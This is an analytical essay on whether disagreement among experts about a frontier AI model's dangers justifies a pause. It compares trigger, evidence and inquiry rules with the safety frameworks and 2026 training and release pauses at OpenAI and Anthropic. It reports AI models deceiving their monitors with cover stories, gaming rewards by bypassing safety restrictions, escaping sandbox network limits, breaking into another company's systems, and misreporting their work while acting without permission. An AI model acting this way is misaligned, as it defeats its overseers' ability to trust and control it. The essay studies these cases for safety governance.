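# Whether expert disagreement about an AI model's dangers is reason enough to pause

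## The decision and the terms needed to make it

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangers before releasing them. Experts who have studied the same results can reach opposite conclusions about whether the work should continue. While they still disagree, someone has to decide whether to keep training the model, let staff use it or offer it to the public.

A dispute of this kind became public on 24 November 2026 at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. More than two dozen sources who knew the internal debates told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Employees disagreed about what should follow. Some insiders thought researchers would find a way to control such models,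 while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones entirely. Another proposal was to keep the strongest models in-house and give outsiders access only through particular products, for example in science or mathematics.

Part of the worry concerned reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error and rewards it for passing tests. More capable models are better at gaming those rewards, sometimes by bypassing safety restrictions. The most advanced models also show less of their reasoning, and according to the sources, some wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

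Mills's sources are unnamed and she gives no number beyond "many", so her report is good evidence of a serious dispute inside both companies but only weak evidence of how many staff take each side. Neither company dismissed the concern. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic acknowledged that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Six days later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further and asked AI developers to agree on limits to how smart their systems become, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

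### The question and three possible rules

Suppose several qualified reviewers examine a model. Most judge that the work can proceed, but one or more dissenters judge the model too dangerous, and still do after everyone has shared what they know and argued it through. Is the disagreement by itself enough reason to pause? A qualified reviewer has the expertise and the access to evidence needed to judge the particular danger in dispute. A pause is a stop to a model's training, internal use or release that the company means to lift if stated conditions are met.

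Whether disagreement by itself justifies a pause is a separate question from whether the evidence behind it does. A dissenter usually has reasons, such as a log showing that the model broke out of its test environment. If the log is alarming enough, it justifies a pause whether or not anyone disputes it. The case is harder when all the reviewers have read the log and still disagree. The disagreement then tells the company only that competent people interpret the same evidence in opposite ways.

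Companies also pause for reasons that have little to do with disagreement. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, its first such pause over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused because its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and because early evidence suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the cyber capability that OpenAI's safety policy labels "Critical". Some people in the industry credited a letter instead. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had asked the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing AI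 development if needed. But the letter concerned the pace of the whole field, while a company with a divided review panel has to decide about one model.

There are at least three rules that such a company might follow.

The simplest option is a trigger rule, under which the company pauses whenever qualified reviewers seriously disagree, whatever its managers think the probability of disaster is. Its attraction is that managers cannot easily argue it away under commercial pressure. Mills's sources worried about that pressure, fearing that executives would choose profits over safety. But capable people may disagree about almost every powerful model, in which case the rule would stop all of them, including those that would have done a great deal of good. The rule also requires a definition of "serious", and most of the difficulty lies in deciding how many reviewers must dissent and how worried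 they must be.

Under an evidence rule, the company treats disagreement among its reviewers as information about the model. It uses the disagreement to revise its estimate of the chance of harm, then applies the same standard it would apply to any other estimate. It could therefore proceed over strong objections if the revised estimate stayed low enough. It might also have to pause when nobody disagrees, since ten reviewers who all see a 5% chance of catastrophe have given it an excellent reason to stop. The rule's weak point is that someone has to judge how much the disagreement should change the estimate, and a company that does this for itself has a stake in the answer.

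Under an inquiry rule, disagreement obliges the company to investigate before going on. Work stops during the investigation, as it would under the trigger rule, but the company can resume after a proper investigation even if the dissenters remain unpersuaded. The trigger rule keeps work stopped for as long as they dissent. An investigation with no end date would remove this difference, and a perfunctory one would make the inquiry rule worthless.

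A company can easily adopt both the inquiry rule and the evidence rule by investigating first and then estimating the danger. The trigger and evidence rules conflict when reviewers are divided and the estimate is low, so the company must then choose which to obey.

### What a pause stops

In mid-August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to take opposite sides on pausing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its most capable models would not require a pause, given the safeguards set out in a 186-page report. OpenAI announced its own pause days later. By the end of the month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had disclosed that Anthropic too had suspended some higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized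 actions* (2026) pointed out that neither company had stopped altogether. The question of whether they should pause can't be answered until someone specifies what would stop.

Training is the stage at which a model acquires its abilities. Some dangers arise during training, before any customer uses the model, because a model in reinforcement learning may run code and use tools, and so may reach systems it was not meant to touch. Stopping training also prevents the creation of a more capable model, which matters most to people who doubt that any safeguard could contain one. But stopping would slow research and, as Nolan noted, risk losing customers to a competitor's better model. It may also reduce safety. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), held in *An Alien Mind* that the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other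 AI. He did not think this justified racing, because he judged that no developer had solved the problems of making models behave as intended and monitoring them well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

A training pause can be narrow. OpenAI's two-week stop applied to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. The company held back its largest planned run for longer, until smaller runs and tests had produced more evidence that the models behaved as intended. A demand to stop training for good has no such condition for ending, and is better described as a demand for a ban.

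Internal use covers what a company's own staff do with a model, including research, coding and testing. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI suspended runs in its research clusters in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. Stopping internal use prevents harm the model might do from inside the company, but it can also interrupt safety research. When OpenAI began moving suspended work into more secure environments, it prioritized safety and alignment work, which suggests that the suspension had interrupted some of it.

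Stopping release prevents harm that outsiders might do with a model, and harm that the model might do once many people are running it. OpenAI made this kind of pause when it delayed Astra, as Axios reported on 7 August in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company loses revenue, and the public loses whatever benefits the model would have brought. The dangers of training and internal use remain. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. Reviewers who agree that a model is unfit for release may therefore still disagree about whether their own colleagues should use it, and a disagreement that justifies one kind of pause does not necessarily justify another.

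### Credences, peers and two kinds of error

A reviewer who calls a model "probably fine" could have a wide range of probabilities in mind, so it helps to ask for a credence, which is how probable a person takes a claim to be, as a number from 0 to 1. A credence of 0.1 is a 10% chance. It expresses a belief, and for an event that has never happened there is no record of past frequencies to check it against. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts for the probability of various harms over five years, let them see one another's answers and reasons, and invited them to revise. On average, the panel gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities if companies and governments carried on as usual. The study presents such figures as summaries of what experts believe, not measured frequencies. The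 same average can come from a panel that largely agrees or from one that is badly split.

A credence alone does not determine whether to pause. Two reviewers may both put the chance of disaster at 1% and still disagree about pausing, because one thinks the benefits of release are worth that risk and the other does not.

How much weight a reviewer should give a colleague's credence depends partly on whether the colleague is an epistemic peer, someone about as well informed and reliable on the question as the reviewer. Croce, in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, ties the answer largely to each party's position before the disagreement occurs. The timing matters because if reviewers could stop counting colleagues as peers simply for reaching a conclusion the reviewer thinks is wrong, nobody would ever have a peer who disagreed. Being qualified is a weaker condition than being a peer. A reviewer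 who has spent an afternoon with the test results and one who has spent three months attacking the model may both be qualified, but they are hardly peers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers as a group began to study these questions rigorously only in this century, so a company that turns to them for guidance will find unresolved disputes.

On any given day, a company either releases an AI model or does not, even if it has suspended judgement on whether the model is dangerous. The outcome of an unresolved dispute therefore depends on the burden of proof, the rule that determines which side loses if neither makes its case. The dispute ends in a pause if those who want to proceed must show that the model is safe, and in a release if the dissenters must show that it is dangerous. A company that waits for scientific consensus on the danger before pausing has in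 effect chosen the second rule.

In August 2026, OpenAI adopted a small, fast version of the cautious arrangement, in which doubt counts in favour of stopping. When its automated monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the warning is mistaken. Such a rule is much easier to follow when the pause affects a single activity than when it affects a company's main product.

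Either arrangement will sometimes give the wrong result. Pausing a model that is acceptably safe is a false alarm, and proceeding with one that is too dangerous is a missed danger. Making one error rarer usually makes the other more common, unless the reviewers get better evidence. Anthropic described a modest case of missed danger in its own training. Automated monitors flagged some of the environments, the artificial tasks on which a model practises, as defective. Human reviewers dismissed some of these warnings as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning, which will probably cause more false alarms.

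Anthropic could find its mistake by going back to check the environments. False alarms about whole models are harder to recognise afterwards, because nobody can observe whether an unreleased model would have been harmless in use. A year without serious harm after a release is also weak evidence of safety if the danger was a small chance of something terrible.

### Ten reviewers

An invented case makes it easier to compare the rules. A company has finished a model and wants to release it. Ten qualified reviewers have seen the same test results, and nothing so far suggests that any of them is better placed to judge than the rest, so they begin as epistemic peers. Each estimates the chance that releasing the model leads to catastrophe by one specified route, such as a cyberattack that the model makes possible. They can use the threshold for "catastrophe" that Saeri and colleagues gave their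 experts, such as more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in damage.

Eight of the reviewers put the risk at 0.1%. Two put it at 10% and judge the model too dangerous to release. They have all discussed it, and none has changed their mind.

These numbers are invented for illustration, and the gap between them is deliberately wide. The Saeri panel's figures can't show which number is closer to the truth, because they cover AI development as a whole over five years, while the reviewers are judging one release and one route to harm.

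Under a trigger rule, a company has to decide whether two dissenters out of ten count as serious disagreement. Under an evidence rule, it needs a single figure to act on, but the ten reviewers have given it two very different ones. Under an inquiry rule, it would ask the two dissenters what they are assuming that the other eight are not, and find out whether any test could show who is right.

In a variant of the case, only one reviewer says 10% and the other nine say 0.1%. This reviewer has the same evidence and credentials as either of the two dissenters in the original case and may be just as likely to be right, but the company will find a lone dissenter much easier to ignore.

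## Who decides at AI companies when researchers disagree

At the large AI companies, executives decide whether to release a model or hold it back. Reviewers like the ten in the invented case can only advise them, and the executives can reject the advice. Each company describes this arrangement in its safety framework, a published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The frameworks describe tests and safeguards in detail but contain very little about what happens when the people reading the results disagree.

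### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers dangers on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tests for three abilities that could lead to them: helping with biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each ability has two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model at the High level makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards ready before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create a danger without precedent, so OpenAI needs safeguards while still developing it.

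At OpenAI, the test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from several parts of the company. The group judges which level a model has reached and whether the planned safeguards are good enough. It can recommend release, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes. If its members disagree, the group could ask for more evaluation, which would be something like following an inquiry rule, but it is not required to.

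If the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can't agree, the chair decides. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the chair and members to one-year terms and can reappoint them. The company's Preparedness Framework has no voting rule. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, but it doesn't require that record to mention a minority view. The chair could therefore issue an unqualified recommendation to proceed even if the group was badly split.

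The chief executive or designate then makes the final decision, including which remaining risks to accept. Leadership can also decide without the group, since OpenAI specifies that the group cannot "filibuster". This is sensible because if advisers could stop a release by failing to reach a conclusion, each would have nearly a veto, and nobody would be answerable for the delay. The drawback is that an executive with a lot to lose from a delay appoints the advisers, chooses who has the final say among them, and can go ahead without hearing from any of them.

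The board can reverse that executive's decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can review them and demand reports. Zico Kolter chairs the committee, and in September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, who has worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government. Members with that background could probably make good use of a dissenting opinion. But leadership has no stated duty to tell them that the advisers were divided, so they may not find out unless they ask.

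OpenAI employees outside the advisory group can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. They can also raise concerns about violations of the framework or how the company implements it. OpenAI promises to investigate possible breaches, though it does not promise to investigate objections from a researcher who accepts that everyone followed the procedure but thinks they reached the wrong answer.

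OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy Californian and European law. It covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage from one incident, and refers readers to the older framework for the details of who decides. It adds a useful requirement that OpenAI write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This would be a natural place to record what a dissenter expects to go wrong, although OpenAI has not committed to doing so.

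In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because the framework no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The changes OpenAI described at the time concern monitoring, security and the evidence of good behaviour it wants to see during training. They do not change the chief executive's authority over releases.

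The 30-minute rule for critical security alerts shifts some power to staff. Suppose two of the three teams that receive an alert think it is false and the third is not sure. They have not conclusively determined that the alert is a mistake, so under the rule as worded, they should pause. This is the closest that either OpenAI or Anthropic comes to making disagreement sufficient to stop work, and it applies to one activity at a time.

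OpenAI has also changed who assesses catastrophic risks from its models. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gave a fair argument for the move, which is that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. But the change may also make it harder to identify the reviewers, and a company needs to know whose judgements to collect before it can count how many of them disagree.

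### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's procedure centres on a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. The report assesses the dangers of Anthropic's models and explains whether the company thinks the benefits justify them. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, company experts draft the report and then ask colleagues to criticise it, particularly for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The report and the criticism both go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about training and release.

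The two decision-makers must promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that chooses most of Anthropic's directors. This is better for a dissenter than OpenAI's arrangement, because the objection reaches people above the chief executive in the dissenter's own words, though usually after the decision. The policy also does not require reviewers to say whether they would go ahead, or require the decision-makers to answer those who would not. A reviewer who thinks the model could cause a catastrophe therefore submits that view as one comment among others, which may concern minor matters such as chart labels.

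Sometimes a company defends a risky release by arguing that its competitors' models already create much the same danger, so its own adds little. If this argument plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to proceed, the board and the trust have a bigger role and must explicitly approve the report.

Access to the evidence also matters, because researchers can't properly review a danger if they haven't seen the passage describing it. Before July 2026, all Anthropic staff with regular clearance were supposed to receive the full report. The company now has to give the unredacted version to at least 200 employees, and everyone else with regular clearance gets a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said it made the change because the company had grown and some of the information was sensitive. These are good reasons, but the change could still leave a knowledgeable sceptic without the relevant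 evidence.

Anthropic more clearly invites disagreement from outside reviewers. It asks them whether they dispute any of the report's key claims and why, and asks them to publish their answers. They may also criticise how the company has treated them, as long as they don't reveal confidential information. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and the trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

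Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when the trust requests one or when a heavily redacted report covers a model that could automate AI research to the degree the policy specifies. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their objections too can arrive after the chief executive has approved it. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier and calls the whole practice an experiment.

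Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. Its log of changes to the policy also records a newer channel for informal questions about possible violations (Anthropic, 2026). Like OpenAI's, these channels are for people who think the company broke its rules, so they are poorly suited to a dispute between two competent people about whether a model is safe.

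The policy commits Anthropic to delay in two cases, both of which depend on competitors. The first is when Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate research to the specified degree, and there is clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon. It will then delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when its competitors can all make such arguments themselves, and Anthropic must delay to match their safety. In other cases it "would strongly consider pausing". An earlier version committed the company to reducing the risks of its own models to acceptable levels whatever others did. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones set the pace of development. Disagreement among its reviewers can still lead to a pause, but only if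 the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer find it persuasive.

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, corporate councils, including the company's AGI Safety Council, review and approve the response when a model nears a dangerous level of ability. That version contains no rule for when a council is split.

These procedures would probably all allow the release in the case of the ten reviewers. At OpenAI, if the ten made up the advisory group, the chair could side with the eight, and the chief executive might see a recommendation that doesn't mention the two dissenters. At Anthropic, the two could put their 10% estimate in writing, and the trustees would eventually read it. Their objection alone wouldn't stop the release at either company, or even start an investigation. Both companies have in effect chosen an evidence rule and left executives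 to judge how much a colleague's dissent counts as evidence.

### Acting on a danger that nobody can rule out

AI companies have more settled procedures for handling uncertainty about a model's dangers than for handling disagreement among researchers. In October 2024, Anthropic moved from relying on tests specified in advance to requiring an affirmative case that each model was far enough from its danger thresholds. Under the new approach, a model could trigger stronger safeguards even if no one had shown that it was dangerous.

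In May 2025, Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4. The company explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether the model had crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could not do so for this one, so it released the model with stronger safeguards as a precaution.

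The May 2025 decision is a good precedent for acting under uncertainty but a weaker one for pausing, because Anthropic could add protections instead. As Anthropic now describes them, these include automated filters on what users ask and what the model answers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways round the filters, and tighter security. If the fear was unfounded, the company had spent money and refused some harmless requests. A false alarm does far more harm when no safeguard would satisfy the dissenters and the only way to act on their warning is to stop.

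The decision also did not depend on a split among reviewers, since everyone at Anthropic could have agreed that the danger was uncertain. But disagreement can make a standard of this kind harder to meet. If two of ten qualified reviewers believe that a model has crossed a threshold, the other eight will have trouble claiming that the company has clearly ruled it out, so the burden of proof favours the dissenters.

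In its governance framework, OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber ability, and brought in stricter security.

OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra, however. Its Preparedness Framework requires it to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI continued some of Astra's training and testing in environments that met the new security requirements, but kept a significant number of other workloads paused. Uncertainty about whether Astra had reached the Critical level was enough for OpenAI to take these precautions, but not to impose the full halt that the framework requires for a model known to have reached that level.

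### Asking staff whether a model could replace them

Anthropic has even polled its own researchers to assess one danger, which is that AI could take over AI research and speed it up so much that people lose track of the risks. Until February 2026, one of the company's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Ordinary tests had become less and less useful for deciding whether a model had reached this threshold, because models did so well on them.

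In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". One of these was a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, reported in the model's system card, the document in which a developer publishes its test results. None of them thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools and supporting software.

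A unanimous answer from 16 people is weaker evidence than it looks. If one in six of all the company's researchers would have said yes, a random sample of 16 would still contain no yes about 5% of the time:

(5/6)^16 ≈ 0.05

So the survey does not rule out a sizeable minority of believers, especially if the sample was not random. Anthropic based its decision on more than such judgements. It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than its predecessor, Opus 4.5.

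In Anthropic's next survey, conducted in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, the 18 respondents disagreed. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so with three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but this time it did not hold those discussions.

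Talking to the outliers is sensible because "replace" is a vague word. Someone who thinks a model can do most of a junior colleague's coding may not believe it could do the whole job. But a company that questions only the people with alarming answers will correct mistakes in only one direction, and some of the 13 who gave the reassuring answer may have misread the question too. Those questioned also work for the company and may guess which answer would be more convenient. A fairer follow-up would put the same questions to a few people from each side and publish the numbers from before and after.

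Anthropic has since raised the threshold. It now counts the threshold as crossed if its models could fully substitute for its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or if AI has probably doubled the pace of progress and looks likely to speed it up further. A poll about entry-level researchers can be only part of the evidence for that judgement.

### OpenAI's September pause and the cancelled release

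OpenAI stopped work twice in September 2026, first on training and then on a release. Yonhap's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) linked the training pause to mounting reports of AI agents going rogue. The Chinese business newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that on 20 September an agent in a restricted test environment got past the limits on its network access. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had suspended training and evaluation of its newest models, and any other use of them that involved tools. ChatGPT and the service for outside developers continued as normal.

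OpenAI paused training even though it considered this incident less serious than earlier ones. It also decided not to restart the affected run, which already penalised this kind of escape, but to begin a new one with more measures to keep the model on task. Training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. An event caught by monitoring triggered the pause, and nothing in these accounts suggests that disagreement among researchers was needed. Disagreement could matter more in deciding when to resume, because the condition is that "we" are confident, and under the framework the chief executive decides whether that condition is met.

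Three days later OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than its predecessor with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more prone to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

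OpenAI gave way after researchers objected, but none of the reports describes a colleague who wanted to release the model, so this was not clearly a victory for dissenters. Test results supported the researchers, and the head of safety systems agreed with them. The case shows that OpenAI will give up a valuable release a few weeks before its debut when the test results are bad. It doesn't show what the company would do if the results looked fine to most reviewers and a few still objected.

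The tests that counted against the model measured dishonesty and overstepping permission, which are not among the three abilities for which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets High and Critical levels. The company seems to have made a broader judgement about whether the model was fit to release, helped by a comparison with the previous model. Reviewers may agree that a model is less honest than the last one even if they can't agree how dangerous it is in absolute terms.

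Reports differed on what OpenAI had decided. Beaumont called it a delay, while Zeff reported that the company was dropping the release and would work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. If Zeff is right, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra rather than pausing it, because there was no condition under which it would release the model. The decision also did nothing to prevent OpenAI from building a stronger model.

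### Resignations and public warnings

Researchers who lose an argument inside a company can leave and continue it in public. Several senior safety staff had left OpenAI by August 2026, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Axios did not establish that they left over safety, but it quoted Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, who thought even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused that summer. If he is right, staff have influence over pauses because the company needs them, although no framework mentions this influence.

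In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, Digital Market Reports wrote that month. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

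These warnings seem to have had some effect. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, partly attributed OpenAI's more cautious mood in September to resignations and the warnings of former researchers. At a staff meeting that month, Sam Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival companies. Disclosures about misbehaving agents came in the same weeks, so it is hard to say how much the people who left contributed.

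A resignation is difficult to use as evidence about a particular model. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%, which he described as a personal estimate, but he also judged current models to be low-risk. It would be a mistake to count him among the experts who want to pause today's models. Coxon's warning was likewise about where the companies are heading. A review panel deciding about one model would need to know which of its dangers the person leaving had in mind and what evidence they had seen.

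Resignations also remove dissent from the panel. If the two dissenters among the ten reviewers followed Bengio's advice and resigned, the remaining eight would all put the risk at 0.1%. The chief executive would then have a unanimous recommendation to release the model, even though nobody had learned anything new about it.

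## What the experts disagree about and whose view counts

Reviewers can agree on how dangerous a model is and still disagree about whether to release it. A company therefore has to find out what an objector is disputing before it treats the objection as a warning about the model.

### Sorting a dispute

Experts who disagree about a model's danger can disagree about the meaning of terms, the test results, what the results imply, where the danger threshold lies, or how much risk is acceptable. Most real disputes mix several of these. It makes sense to start with the terms, because disagreements about them are the easiest to fix.

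The panel that Saeri and colleagues assembled gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities within five years. Earlier forecasting tournaments had produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for AI catastrophe by 2030. These estimates are not directly comparable, because the panel counted a million deaths as a catastrophe, while one of the tournaments required about 800 million. Two people with the same expectations about the future could therefore give very different answers. Similarly, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that some people use "doom" to mean human extinction and others use it to mean a permanent loss of power. Disagreement over what words mean is not evidence about the danger, and it goes away once everyone agrees on the event and the period.

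Reviewers can then check whether the experts accept the same record of what happened. The dismissed warnings about Anthropic's training environments involved a dispute over a fact that someone could check. Disagreement over test results is evidence about the danger, because if the dissenter is right, the model has done or learned something that the majority thinks it hasn't. It is also the easiest evidence to check, since repeating a test may settle the disagreement.

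Experts can accept the same results and still predict different outcomes. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about whether AI could take over AI research. Some cited measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tracks the length of tasks AI agents can complete. One researcher at a leading company reasoned that if the trend held, agents would reach 40-hour tasks after about five more doublings, and "you can put it on a calendar". A PhD student doubted that such progress would extend to groundbreaking ideas, because even people can rarely tell in advance which ideas those are. Evidence that agents can complete longer tasks would not resolve this disagreement, since a model might get better at carrying out research without getting better at choosing what to research. The disagreement is still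 evidence about the danger because it concerns what will happen, though no existing test can resolve it.

Experts who disagree about thresholds may disagree about the danger itself or only about how much margin of safety to leave. The researchers in those interviews were split over "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments when AI crosses them. One forecaster complained that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger behind it. Suppose two reviewers agree that a model can do the work of a junior AI researcher, but only one thinks this crosses the line. She may draw the line there because she expects AI progress to run out of control from that point, which is a claim about the danger. But if she only wants a wider margin of safety, she and her colleague may expect the same future.

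Disagreement about how much risk is acceptable is not evidence of how large the risk is. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a survey of national security practitioners in which 61% put the chance of an AI catastrophe at or above their own limit for continuing to push for US leadership in AI. Each respondent chose their own limit, so the 61% could include someone who thinks a catastrophe unlikely but intolerable, and the other 39% could include someone who thinks it fairly likely but worth risking. A company has good reason to listen to people who will bear a risk they don't want, but it shouldn't treat their reluctance as evidence that the harm is more likely.

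Asking each reviewer to estimate the probability of the same event distinguishes most of these cases. If two reviewers give the same probability but still disagree about release, they disagree about how much risk is acceptable, or about a threshold used as a proxy for it. If their probabilities differ, they disagree about the results or what the results imply.

The ten reviewers are estimating the probability of the same event from the same test results, but their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred. They probably disagree about what the results imply, and the company should treat the dissent as evidence about the danger. It should also ask the two dissenters how they got to 10%, in case either of them wanted to stop the release and chose a number to justify it.

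### Field's survey of AI experts

Reviewers bring general beliefs about AI to any particular set of results. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to find out which beliefs separate worried experts from unworried ones. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 replied. About 66% of respondents were academic researchers, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. All had taken graduate courses in machine learning or had at least a year's professional experience in it.

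Field asked how far they agreed with nine statements. The table's first column of figures gives the share who agreed, and the others give each group's average on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement, in brief | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
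|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or later, may have welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
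| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The answers tended to fall into two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool. They thought that it would have no goals of its own, that people could switch it off, and that talk of catastrophe was overblown, and they usually wanted AGI sooner. People in the other cluster saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent, more like a species than a piece of software, and expected it to try to preserve itself. They wanted more caution and were more likely to work in AI safety.

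The groups differed surprisingly little on whether AI would develop drives for self-preservation. They disagreed much more about whether people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, which suggests that control is the more important point of dispute. But the group of safety researchers had at most ten people, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, so their averages are rough.

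Field also tested whether experts knew some basic ideas from AI safety. Only 47% knew the alignment problem (the challenge of getting AI to pursue human values and interests) well or fairly well. The figure was 23% for scalable oversight, which means keeping control of systems more capable than the people supervising them, and 21% for instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as staying in operation. It was just 8% for coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. But almost everyone knew the basic concepts of machine learning, though the safety researchers were somewhat weaker on the more technical ones.

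Experts who knew the safety ideas were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field infers that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. That may be true, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers. The link is also modest, since knowing instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking that people overstate the risks, and so accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

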